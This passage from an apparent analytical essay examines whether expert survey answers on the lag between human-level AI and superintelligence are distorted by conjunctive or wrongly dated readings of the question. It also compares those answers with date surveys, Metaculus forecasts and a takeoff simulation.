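In *SeaTE*, Giustinelli and Shapiro (2018) used "assume that" questions to study how health affects retirement. They asked older workers for the chance that they would still be working in two and four years if they were in high health, and if they were in low health. The title stands for "subjective ex ante treatment effect", the difference between a person's two answers. At two years, this difference averaged 28.5 percentage points. On average, the workers gave an 83.4% chance of being in high health and a 65.9% chance of working.

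A worker with these average figures would be consistent if she gave about a 71% chance of working in high health and 42% in low health, because 83.4% × 71% + 16.6% × 42% is about 66%. The averages also suggest that not everyone used the conjunctive reading. If everyone had given the probability of both being in low health and working, those answers would have averaged at most 16.6%. The high-health answers would then have had to average at least 49.3% to bring the total to 65.9%, putting them about 33 points or more above the low-health answers.

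In the journal version of *SeaTE*, Giustinelli and Shapiro (2024) report that the conditional answers predict whether people go on to work. This is better evidence than consistency, since consistent answers can still be wrong. But the workers knew their own jobs, finances and health, and many had probably seen colleagues retire after an illness, whereas nobody has seen what happens after human-level AI arrives.

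People do worse with assumptions far from their experience. The review by López-Astorga and colleagues describes a study by Khemlani and colleagues (2015) in which 43 people answered 16 sets of questions about unique events. In one set, participants estimated the chance of a substantial decrease in terrorist activity over the next ten years, "assuming that" terrorists would use a nuclear weapon in that decade. They also estimated the probability of each event on its own.

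Three such numbers can be inconsistent. If a person gives the attack a 60% chance, the decrease an 80% chance assuming the attack, and the decrease a 40% chance overall, she is implying a 48% chance that both will happen, which is more than the 40% she gave the decrease. Khemlani's team found contradictions on almost a quarter of the trials, compared with about half expected from random answers, and 42 of the 43 participants contradicted themselves at least once.

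On 63% of trials, people's conditional answers differed only slightly from their estimates for the outcome alone. People also gave the conditional answer faster if they had already estimated the outcome without the assumption. López-Astorga and colleagues therefore think that people often start from their estimate without the assumption and adjust it slightly, which would also explain the small effect of supposing in the election experiment.

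With the lag question, it would be difficult to tell this habit from the conjunctive reading. Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI requires HLMI, so its overall probability equals the probability of both events. If someone's correct lag answer is 75% and they give HLMI a 40% chance, that probability is 30%. They would answer 30% under the conjunctive reading, and perhaps 35% or 40% if they slightly adjusted their ordinary estimate.

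Telling people to make their probabilities sum to 100% doesn't necessarily improve their thinking. In experiments by Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2019), participants considered an everyday conditional and four possible combinations of events. For each combination, they estimated the probability that the conditional was true and the combination occurred. Only one combination can occur, so the total should not exceed 100%, but it averaged 207%. When participants in another experiment were told to make the numbers sum to 100%, they did, but ranked the combinations in the same order as before. Over and colleagues gave the same instruction for the combinations of events in their study of causal conditionals, so the consistency of those answers is weak evidence that people reason consistently without help.

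Evidence of this kind about expert forecasters is hard to find. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor AI Impacts asked for the overall probability of superintelligence, so their surveys don't allow a direct check.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that failing to take an assumption seriously can ruin a multi-step forecast. His main example was an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% for all six. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

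Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy" and gives several causes. Forecasters may use the ordinary probability of each stage instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages went well. They may forget other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. The most important cause for the lag question is that people find it hard to change their minds far enough, even when they know they should assume success at the earlier stages. For example, imagining Trump winning four times would not persuade them that they had misjudged him, although seeing it happen would.

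An invented example shows how large the change should be. Suppose a commentator thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, and a weak one has a 40% chance. At the start, the candidate's chance of passing the last two stages is 22.5%. But a strong candidate is much more likely to pass the first four, so after four successes the chance that the candidate is strong rises to 74%, and the chance of passing the last two rises to 64%. A commentator who imagines the four successes but still thinks the candidate is probably weak will give an answer that is far too low.

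The Silver example doesn't isolate this cause very well. By the time of the comparison, traders in the markets knew that Trump had passed four stages, but also how he had won and who was left in the race. Someone who had perfectly imagined only the four successes might still have given less than 74%. Trump's success also doesn't by itself show that Silver was wrong, because events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time.

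Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's forecast about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, he had given a low probability that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a society that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He agreed, though, that it is hard to react to an imagined success as one would to a real one, and called this a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

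A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make the later steps more likely. A forecaster would have to think of such explanations and adjust every later probability to match.

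Kaufman still defended the method, on the grounds that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about how a plan will turn out. He also says that when businesses estimate what share of people will make a purchase, estimating the share who will complete each step works much better than guessing the final share directly. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used staged estimates "all the time", though this is one person's memory rather than a test.

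The method can also produce estimates that are too high. If a forecaster gives each of six steps a 90% chance when the correct figure is 80%, the total comes to 53% instead of 26%. The post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* considers events that could happen in any of several ways, where small overestimates for each way add up. Someone answering the lag question might think of four ways to get from HLMI to superintelligence: more investment, faster chips, skills copied between machines, and AI doing AI research. If each had an independent 20% chance of being enough, the total would be 59%, but if the correct figure were 10% each, it would be 34%.

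The lag question has only one assumption, so answering it doesn't require multiplying a long chain of moderate probabilities. But someone who doubts HLMI because she thinks learning from data can't produce general intelligence has to imagine that it can, or that somebody found another method, and then ask what else that discovery would make possible. If she keeps her original view of how hard AI is, she will probably underestimate the chance of superintelligence.

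Reluctance to give extreme probabilities would raise the 2-year answers of people who should be near 0% and lower the 30-year answers of people who should be near 100%. So a low answer on the lag question isn't always evidence that someone failed to accept the assumption, and some answers may be too high.

### What carries over to AI researchers

The conjunctive reading is probably less common among AI researchers than among participants in the card experiments. Many machine learning researchers use conditional probabilities in their work, and Nakamura and colleagues cite studies in which people who gave the conditional probability had higher cognitive ability than those who gave conjunctive answers. The lag question also states the assumption before asking for a number, which makes the conjunctive reading less likely. It would be surprising if as many as half of researchers made this mistake.

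Trouble imagining the assumed world seems more likely to carry over. Khemlani's participants had to consider single events with no frequencies to count, which is much more like answering the lag question than judging probabilities in a pack of cards. Technical training helps people understand conditional probability, but not what a world with HLMI would be like. Few ESPAI respondents had thought extensively about the subject before the survey.

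Expertise could also make the lag question harder to answer. A researcher who has spent years on problems that current systems can't solve has detailed reasons for thinking progress is slow, and she has to set many of them aside at once to answer the question. But some of her reasons, such as the time that physical experiments take, would still apply after HLMI. Her lower answer may therefore reflect a failure of imagination or a sound judgment about those obstacles, and we can't tell which from the experiments.

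The likely error also differs between respondents. A person who is nearly certain that HLMI will exist hardly has to assume anything, so neither the conjunctive reading nor a reluctance to accept the assumption can change her answer much. A strong skeptic has much more doubt to set aside, so if AI researchers answer as the people in these experiments did, skeptics' answers to the lag question are the most likely to be too low.

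## Signs in the survey data that respondents did or did not accept the assumption

If skeptics let their doubts about human-level AI lower their lag answers, the published results should show signs of it, which would depend on the mistake they made. Lena, the robotics researcher, gave superintelligence a 60% chance within 2 years of HLMI and a 90% chance within 30. Suppose she thinks HLMI has a 70% chance of ever existing, but only a 4% chance of existing by 2043. If she had misread the question in 2013, her answers would have been very different.

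| How Lena takes the question | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| As the survey meant it | 60% | 90% |
| Conjunctive reading (will HLMI and superintelligence both happen?) | 42% | 63% |
| Now-clock reading (will superintelligence exist by 2015, or by 2043?) | about 0% | 4% or less |

Under the conjunctive reading, the respondent multiplies both of her answers by 70%. Under the now-clock reading, she counts the 2 or 30 years from the day of the survey instead of from the arrival of HLMI. Her answer then can't be higher than the probability she gives to HLMI arriving by that date, because superintelligence has to come after HLMI.

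### How much the conjunctive reading could hide

The conjunctive reading lowers an answer only if the respondent doubts that HLMI will ever exist, and most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had little doubt. Only 28 of the 170 (16.5%) ticked "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI, and only 7 (4.1%) did so for a 50% chance. The other 142 therefore gave HLMI at least a 90% chance of existing eventually. If one of them entered 75% because of the conjunctive reading, her conditional probability was at most

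75% / 90% = 83%

so the mistake took no more than about 8 points off her answer.

A similar limit applies to many ESPAI respondents. When AI Impacts asked for dates in 2016, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 100 years, so at least half of that group thought HLMI was at least 90% likely to exist eventually. If one of them answered 50% to the lag question without accepting the assumption, their conditional probability would be at most 56%.

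The mistake could have lowered the answers of the 28 skeptics in the first survey much more. Of these, 21 ticked a box giving HLMI between a 50% and a 90% chance of ever existing, 5 ticked between 10% and 50%, and 2 ticked less than 10%. If we assume chances of 70%, 30% and 5% for these three groups and 95% for everyone else, the average for all 170 respondents is 89%. Suppose also that everyone had the same conditional probability. If everyone made the mistake, the reported mean of 62% for the 30-year period would correspond to a true mean of about 70%. If only a quarter of respondents made it, the true mean would be about 64%.

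The median is harder to correct. If all 28 skeptics gave low answers but should have given very high ones, correcting them would move the median to about two-thirds of the way up the original ranking. The published results don't include the answer at that position, so the 83% limit, which holds for a confident respondent who entered 75%, may not hold for the group's median.

The limit also depends on the assumption, made only in the date question, that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who gave HLMI a 90% chance on that assumption, and a 10% chance to a disaster that would end AI research, would put the overall probability of HLMI at 81%. A conjunctive answer of 75% could then reflect a conditional probability of 93%.

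Some respondents may also have had doubts that they didn't express by ticking "never". Müller and Bostrom's first question asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only 7 people ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. More than 20 people must therefore have ruled out every method and still named a year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing.

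Some respondents who ticked the box may have taken it to mean that no single method would be enough. Others may have used it to express a general doubt because the question gave them no better place to do so. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of remarks by Müller and Bostrom's respondents, Tom Ziemke complained that the list should have included "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved".

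### Counting from the day of the survey

Counting the years from the survey date instead of from HLMI would have lowered the answers much more, so that reading is easier to test. The table compares each median lag answer with an estimate of the probability the same group gave to HLMI arriving within 30 years of the survey. The estimates are linear interpolations between the published dates for HLMI. For 2023, they use the 50% and 80% dates from Adamczewski's reanalysis.

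| Survey or group | Chance of HLMI within 30 years of the survey | Median lag answer for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 40% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 53% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 41% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 39% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 33% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 40% | 60% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 53% | 60% |

In every row, the lag answers are higher than the chances of HLMI. They would be lower if most respondents had counted from the day of the survey. The straight-line estimates of the chances of HLMI may be a few points off, but in five of the seven rows the chance of HLMI within 30 years must be below 50%, because the group's 50% date was more than 30 years away.

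The evidence is weaker for the most-cited authors and for 2023. A respondent could count the 30 years from the day of the survey and still assume that HLMI will eventually arrive. If she thinks HLMI has a 90% chance of ever existing, that assumption raises her chance of HLMI within 30 years from 53% to 59%, close to the 2023 median lag answer of 60%. In 2016, the same assumption would raise it only from 33% to 37%, still well below that year's median lag answer of 50%.

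The 2-year answers are even harder to explain if respondents were counting from the day of the survey. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 10 years gave a median of 1%, while the median answer for the chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI was 10%. Anyone who gave both answers and counted from the day of the survey would have to think superintelligence within 2 years was ten times as likely as HLMI within 10. Respondents asked for dates instead of probabilities expected HLMI sooner, but their median date for a 10% chance was still 15 years away.

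AI Impacts also asked about the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology after HLMI. The median answer for 30 years after HLMI was 80%, far above the estimated chance of HLMI itself within 30 years, even in the 2023 survey. This suggests that respondents accepted the assumption that HLMI already existed. The evidence is imperfect because the question attributes the speed-up to "machine intelligence", and a respondent might expect AI weaker than HLMI to be enough.

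However, these comparisons don't rule out that a large minority counted from the wrong date. Suppose 60 of 100 people understand the question and give answers spread evenly from 40% to 100%, so that their median is 70%. The other 40 count from the day of the survey and answer 20%. The median for all 100 is then 50%, the same as in ESPAI 2016. So probably fewer than half of respondents made this mistake, but that could still be enough to lower the median by 20 points.

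Respondents were probably more likely to overlook the assumption in the first survey, where Müller and Bostrom asked about the 2 or 30 years "thereafter", a word that a hurried reader could miss. AI Impacts put "within thirty years of that point" next to the box where respondents typed their answers.

### What happened when HLMI seemed closer

The lag medians stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, even though the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. If many respondents had understood the question but given low answers because HLMI felt too remote to take seriously, the lag answers should have risen.

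The dates changed too much for chance to explain. Grace and colleagues found that, among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average date for a 50% chance of HLMI, excluding extreme answers, moved about 12 years earlier in the 2023 survey (confidence interval roughly 8 to 17 years). The date for automating the work of AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier.

This is further evidence against the now-clock reading, because the estimates in the table imply that people who counted from the day of the survey should have raised their answers by about 13 points. The same result is much weaker evidence against the conjunctive reading, because a person can expect HLMI 13 years sooner without thinking it any more likely to exist eventually.

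Answers could also have shifted somewhat even though the medians stayed stable. People tend to answer in round numbers, and if 15% of respondents entered exactly 60%, the share who answered less than 60% could be anywhere from about 35% to 50% without changing the median. The 2023 median also has a standard error of about 3 points if answers were spread evenly, and the 2022 median may be less precise. If only a quarter of respondents let the date of HLMI affect their answers, the change might have been too small to detect.

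The wider range of publication venues in 2023 doesn't seem to have affected the HLMI dates. Grace and colleagues found that the dates differed by only about three months between people who had published at the original two conferences and people who had not. They don't give the same comparison for the lag answers. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which could have affected how much respondents were thinking about dates when they reached the lag question.

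Respondents could give a stable answer without thinking carefully about the assumption. Many may write 60% whenever they think something is somewhat more likely than not, and they would then give the same lag answer in both years, whatever had happened to AI in between.

The change from 2016 to 2022 slightly favors the reading that respondents counted the 30 years from the survey date rather than from the arrival of HLMI. The date by which the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance barely moved, but six years had passed, so HLMI was closer to the day of the survey. The estimated chance of HLMI within 30 years rose from 33% to 40%, and the median answer to the lag question rose from 50% to 60%. But a rise of that size could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence.

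Asking the same people twice would avoid the problem of changing samples. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the 2019 follow-up to ESPAI did this for other forecasts, recontacting people from the 2016 survey and matching the answers of 49 of them individually. If AI Impacts had asked the same people the lag question before and after ChatGPT's release, it could have checked whether those who moved their HLMI dates the most also raised their lag answers.

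### Why the skeptical groups gave lower answers

The differences between Müller and Bostrom's four groups are the clearest sign that doubt might have lowered some answers. The AGI conference-goers expected HLMI earliest and gave by far the highest probabilities on the lag question.

The conjunctive reading can't explain a difference that large. For it to account for the gap between the AGI conference-goers' 90% and the most-cited authors' 50%, the most-cited authors would have to give HLMI only a 56% chance of ever existing. But most of them had little doubt that HLMI would eventually exist, since their median date for a 90% chance of it was 2070, just five years later than the AGI conference-goers' date.

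Respondents may have failed to imagine how much the arrival of HLMI would change their other beliefs, as people often do in psychological experiments. Or they may have believed that AI is hard both before and after human level. Someone with that view should give a late date for HLMI and a low probability on the lag question even if they fully accept the assumption, so the group results fit both explanations.

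Some comments on PT-AI's page give reasons for a low answer that are unrelated to doubt about HLMI. Bridget Cooper wasn't sure what a machine could learn once it was better than humans, "since we only learn from others". Pei Wang expected researchers to achieve artificial general intelligence, but not necessarily in a form that surpasses people in most professions, because machines with very different experiences would solve different problems.

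J. Mark Bishop is the best example of a respondent who did not accept the assumption. Bishop argued that a machine able to do most professions would need a broad understanding that no algorithm could plausibly provide, and wrote that this forced an answer of "never" to the question about dates and "zero" to the lag question. But if HLMI existed, the argument would have been wrong or somebody would have found a way around it, so it is a reason to doubt HLMI but not to doubt that superintelligence would follow.

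Bishop's answer is easier to defend if we take "never" to mean a probability of exactly zero. The formula for conditional probability would then require dividing by zero, so the question would have no correct answer. Bishop had to enter something, and Müller and Bostrom's list of percentages had no option for rejecting the assumption.

Ziemke had foreseen this problem. He found it odd to force "non-believers" to assume that HLMI would exist, and asked whether this would make their answers very hard to interpret. By contrast, Roman Yampolskiy called the date of HLMI "completely irrelevant", since it could come in 20 years or in 500, and wrote that people should worry about its impact instead. Someone with that view would have little trouble separating the question of when HLMI will arrive from the question of how soon superintelligence will follow.

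In the roughly 70 comments on the page, only Bishop reports answering zero for the lag out of disbelief in HLMI. Few other commenters mention their lag answers, so there could be more such cases. At the extreme, if all 28 people who ticked "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI had entered 0% for the 30-year period, the mean for the remaining 142 would be 74% instead of the overall 62%. It is very unlikely that all 28 did so, because at least 21 of them thought HLMI had an even chance or better of existing eventually.

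### Mistakes on other questions

ESPAI respondents made mistakes on other questions that could also affect the lag question. For each milestone, AI Impacts asked for three pairs of years and probabilities. In 2023, some people gave a milestone a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed 555 such answers from 206 participants, about 7% of those who answered these questions. In 2022 they removed 92 answers from 38 participants, about 5%.

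Some of these people probably gave a separate probability for each period. A person who entered 50% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 20% for 50 years may have meant a 50% chance in the first decade, 30% in the second and 20% in the next three, which adds up to 100%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also removed 117 answers that added up to 100% from 67 participants who had given falling probabilities on another question.

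Respondents who made the same mistake on the lag question, treating the two periods as separate rather than cumulative, would give a 30-year answer that was too low. For example, someone who saw a 10% chance of superintelligence in the first 2 years and a further 50% chance in the next 28 should enter 10% and 60%, but would enter 10% and 50%. Those answers still rise, so nobody could identify the mistake from them.

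Grace and colleagues excluded no answers to the intelligence explosion questions, which included the lag question, and suggest that none were invalid. If respondents had given lower probabilities for longer periods as often as they did in the milestone questions, about nine of the 282 lag answers would have been invalid. Either respondents found the lag question easier, perhaps because it had two periods instead of three, or the check covered only impossible numbers such as 120%.

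Another question was hypothetical, like the lag question, and it seems to have confused more people. AI Impacts asked respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if there had been only half as much of an input such as funding or research effort. Grace and colleagues got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

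Respondents could have misread the funding question because it asks how much *less* progress there would have been. Someone who thought funding made no difference should enter 0%, but might enter 100% because all of the progress would still have happened. The lag question doesn't have this problem, so the extreme answers are a sign that researchers can misread a hypothetical question, but only weak evidence that they misread the lag question.

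### People who would not answer

Skeptics who refused to take part could not lower the results by entering zeros. Hubert Dreyfus, for instance, rejected the whole questionnaire, so the data don't include his view of what would follow HLMI. If many people like him stayed away, the respondents may have been more likely to accept the assumption than AI researchers in general.

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out how non-respondents differed. They randomly chose 11 people from the Philosophy and Theory of AI conference and 17 of the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to answer. One person from the conference and two of the most-cited authors did.

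We can work out the dates in these late answers from Müller and Bostrom's report of how far they were from the rest of each group. The two most-cited authors' answers averaged 2015, 2025 and 2030 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, much earlier than their group's medians of 2024, 2050 and 2070. The conference participant gave later dates than was typical of their own group, with 2031 for a 10% chance and nearly 2250 for a 90% chance.

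Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they considered the sample too small for a confident judgment. The other 25 people still didn't answer, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view of the questionnaire would probably have been among them. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the dates for HLMI, so the follow-up doesn't show how the three late respondents answered the lag question.

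Refusals are less of a concern in ESPAI, at least among people who started the survey. On average, 96% of those who saw a question in 2023 answered it, so if the lag question was typical, only about a dozen people skipped it. But 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted never took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by comparing it with a larger one that had a 4% response rate. That is a fair point about the overall method, but it doesn't show whether the people who didn't take part would have accepted the assumption.

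AI Impacts probably lost fewer skeptics at the invitation stage than Müller and Bostrom did, because it paid people and told them little about the questions beforehand. Someone who thought HLMI was nonsense had little reason to decline the invitation, and the payment gave them some reason to finish once they saw the questions. This makes the sample more representative, but more of the lag answers may have come from people who didn't accept the assumption.

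### What individual answers could settle

We can't tell from the medians whether the people who doubted HLMI also gave low answers to the lag question. That would require linking each person's answers, which no published analysis seems to have done. Adamczewski reanalyzed the individual answers about dates, but not their relationship to the lag answers. For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts calculated correlations between answers to its three questions about an intelligence explosion, among people who received more than one of them, but these correlations don't involve the date of HLMI.

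Scott Alexander also lacked individual answers when he discussed the 2016 results on his blog, Slate Star Codex. To estimate how many experts thought that AI might arrive soon and be both superintelligent and hostile, he could only multiply the shares who held each view, 50%, 40% and 70%, to get 14%. He acknowledged that this would be wrong if the views were related.

The raw answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey may now be hard to get. The page where they said the answers could be found, PT-AI's *ai polls*, now has only a reference to their paper. For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues point to anonymized data on the Open Science Framework.

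One test using Müller and Bostrom's data would be to compare the lag answers of the 28 people who ticked "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI with those of the other 142. If the two groups gave similar answers, doubts about HLMI probably had little effect. If the 28 gave lower answers, they might not have accepted the assumption, or they might have thought that AI is hard at every stage. The comparison would also be imprecise, because with only 28 people in one group, a difference of less than about 20 points between the medians could be chance.

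Individual answers from some of the 28 could still be clear evidence. Under the conjunctive reading, a respondent's lag answer can't be higher than the probability they give to HLMI ever existing. Someone who ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI but entered 80% for superintelligence within 30 years of it can't have been using that reading. Many 0% answers for the 30-year period would suggest that respondents were using it, especially if they came from people who ticked "never" for a 10% or 50% chance.

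ESPAI's data would allow a similar test of the now-clock reading. Half of the people asked about HLMI gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. An analyst could count those whose 30-year lag answer was higher than their own probability of HLMI within 40 years. They almost certainly didn't count from the day of the survey, because superintelligence within 30 years can't be more likely than HLMI within 40. Someone who counted from that day but assumed HLMI would eventually arrive could be a partial exception, so the analyst should look for clear differences. Lower lag answers wouldn't show how people counted, since someone who expects HLMI very soon could read the question correctly and still give a low answer.

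AI Impacts also ran, in effect, an experiment on whether doubts about HLMI spill over into the lag answers. It randomly assigned respondents to give either years or probabilities for HLMI, and in 2023 the forecast from those who gave probabilities was 17 years later. Random assignment means the two groups should have had the same views on average about how hard AI is. If the people who had just given later HLMI forecasts also gave lower lag answers, a consistent belief that AI is hard couldn't explain the difference.

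This comparison has weaknesses too. People who gave probabilities for HLMI had just entered several numbers, many of them low, and might have kept entering low numbers out of habit. Each group would also have only about 140 people in 2023, so the medians would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be clearly more than chance. Combining data from all three surveys would make the test more sensitive.

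## What date questions and forecasting models add

Researchers can also estimate the lag by asking for a date for human-level AI and a date for superintelligence, then taking the difference. Respondents don't have to assume that human-level AI exists. A skeptic can express her doubts by giving late dates or answering "never", so the conjunctive reading isn't a problem.

### Asking for two dates

In 2023, the AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) asked a nationally representative sample of US adults when they expected AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives the median answers as 2 years for AGI and 5 years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

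Subtracting these figures puts superintelligence three years after AGI and at the same time as human-level AI, but the result can differ from the median lag that respondents expect. For example, three respondents might expect human-level AI in 1, 5 and 20 years, and superintelligence in 4, 5 and 60 years, respectively. Both medians are 5 years, as in AIMS, but the lags are 3, 0 and 40 years, with a median of 3 and an average of about 14.

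Because the medians are equal, some respondents must have given the same number for human-level AI and superintelligence, or put superintelligence first. If every respondent had put superintelligence later, its median would have been later too.

Some respondents to the Sentience Institute's survey may not have seen any difference between the terms. The institute deliberately left them undefined because it wanted to know what the public expects, based on the public's own understanding of the words. Respondents put AGI three years before human-level AI, although many researchers use the two names for the same thing. Nobody can score the forecasts without definitions. The median date for AGI was 2025, and whether that was right depends on what each respondent meant by AGI.

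Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows put a date question to experts, but only about superintelligence, so it has no second date to compare.

In a more recent survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 US national security practitioners, most of them current or former government staff, between April 30 and July 15, 2026. They defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligent ones as significantly surpassing humans in all domains. The median best guess was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for the transition from AGI to superintelligence.

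Those medians are six years apart, but the median gap was five years. The five-year figure is better because it is based on each respondent's own gap between the two dates.

Twenty respondents said the transition would never happen, which gives no gap in years, so the median presumably leaves them out. If all 111 people answered, counting those 20 as the longest gaps would move the median to about the 62nd percentile of the other 91. The median would still be at most ten years, because 81% of respondents expected the transition within ten years of AGI.

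This is far shorter than the lag in ESPAI, where a straight line between the medians crosses 50% after about 24 years. We would expect this difference if doubts about HLMI had lowered the ESPAI answers, since the security practitioners were not asked to accept an assumption. But almost three years of fast progress separate the two surveys, and security practitioners are not AI researchers. "Knowledge and intelligence" also leaves out the manual skills that ESPAI's "all professions" includes. To separate these explanations, someone would have to randomly assign people from one group to the lag question or the pair of date questions.

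Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited a nonrandom sample, sending 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and they warn that people who see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented. Even so, several respondents said AGI and superintelligence were not useful ideas, and some complained that companies define the terms to suit their own interests.

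### Forecasting the number of months

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and have them scored for accuracy. One user, casens (2021), asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how much time would pass between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Forecasters enter a whole probability curve instead of a probability for one or two periods.

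The median on casens's question was 42.2 months in November 2024, 29.9 months in July 2025 and 32.6 months in October 2025, the most recent figure found, when 332 people had made forecasts. The July forecast on Metaculus was very wide, with a 25% chance of a lag under about 8 months, a 25% chance of more than 10 years and a 12% chance of more than 50 years. Reading between those points gives roughly a 45% chance that the lag is at most 2 years and a little over an 80% chance that it is at most 30. The ESPAI medians for the same periods are 10% and 60%.

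The starting point makes this difference more surprising. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, lists the criteria in Metaculus's separate question about weak AGI. A single system has to:

- pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- answer at least 90% of questions on a test of common-sense language understanding;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT;
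- learn the video game "Montezuma's Revenge" from less than 100 hours of play.

A system could do all of this and still be unable to do most jobs. If the lag question uses the same criteria, the lag starts well before either survey's HLMI, so it should be longer.

The end point may also be easier to reach. Another Metaculus question asks about a stronger general AI, which has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model Ferrari, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. According to the post, the lag question uses the same definition for its end point, but the definition of weak AGI is unclear. If the post is right about the end point, the "superintelligence" in the question could be much less capable than the kind Müller and Bostrom describe, which would make the short lag less remarkable.

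At the time of the post, the median dates were April 2026 for weak AGI and January 2031 for the stronger version, about 57 months apart, but the median answer to the lag question was 25.8 months. One commenter pointed out that these figures can differ even if every forecaster is consistent, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Others suggested that different people answer each question, or that forecasters forget to update some of their answers.

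The Sentience Institute found that Metaculus forecasts from December 2023 put superintelligence almost four years before AGI. Forecasters predicted weak AGI in October 2026, superintelligence two years after weak AGI, and AGI in August 2032. This ordering can occur when a platform uses similar names for milestones with very different criteria.

A lag question on a forecasting platform also needs a rule for what happens if the first event never occurs. The Metaculus question is due to resolve in 2200. If weak AGI hasn't arrived by then, there will be no date to count the lag from. Platforms normally cancel such questions without scoring anyone.

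This rule rewards forecasters for answering on the assumption that AGI will arrive. They are scored only if it does, so a forecaster who doubts it gains nothing by entering a longer lag. Survey respondents have no such incentive. The incentive is weak here, though, because many forecasters may die before the question resolves. Those who hope to see their scores also have a reason to think mainly about worlds where AGI arrives soon, and the lag in those worlds may be shorter or longer than in others.

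If AGI arrives but superintelligence never follows, the lag would presumably count as more than 600 months, the longest lag the question allows. The 12% in July 2025 therefore reflects both doubt that superintelligence is possible and the expectation that it might take more than 50 years.

### Separating whether from when

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those forecasts are about other kinds of AI progress, not the date superintelligence will arrive.

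The highlights the Forecasting Research Institute has published from several rounds in 2025 and 2026 don't include a lag question or a date question about superintelligence. In a related round, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel forecast how AI would affect AI research, because some experts expect that effect to cause an explosion in capabilities.

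The panel has forecast AGI in a form that would also suit superintelligence. In a round held in April and May 2026, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents gave the probability that AGI would exist before 2100, and then the year they expected it if it did. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

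Combining the two answers moves the date later. The overall probability reaches 50% when the probability given AGI this century reaches

50% / 80% = 62.5%

Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057. A headline could truthfully report either year, but only the later one includes the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

The institute also made "human-level" less vague. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. It then asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. A lag question could count from the day the panel reached that majority, which would give it a clear starting date. But a panel might take a year or two to agree, and a fast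 takeoff could be over by then.

### Simulating both stages together

A simulation can produce both a date and a lag. Since December 2025, the AI Futures Project has used a single model to forecast the automation of coding and the arrival of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each run starts with values for uncertain quantities, such as how much effective compute it takes to automate coding, and then simulates forward in time. AI first takes over coding, until a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions, until it becomes what the group calls a superhuman AI researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI than have a team of the world's best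 human researchers with no AI. AI doing AI research then drives progress toward superintelligence.

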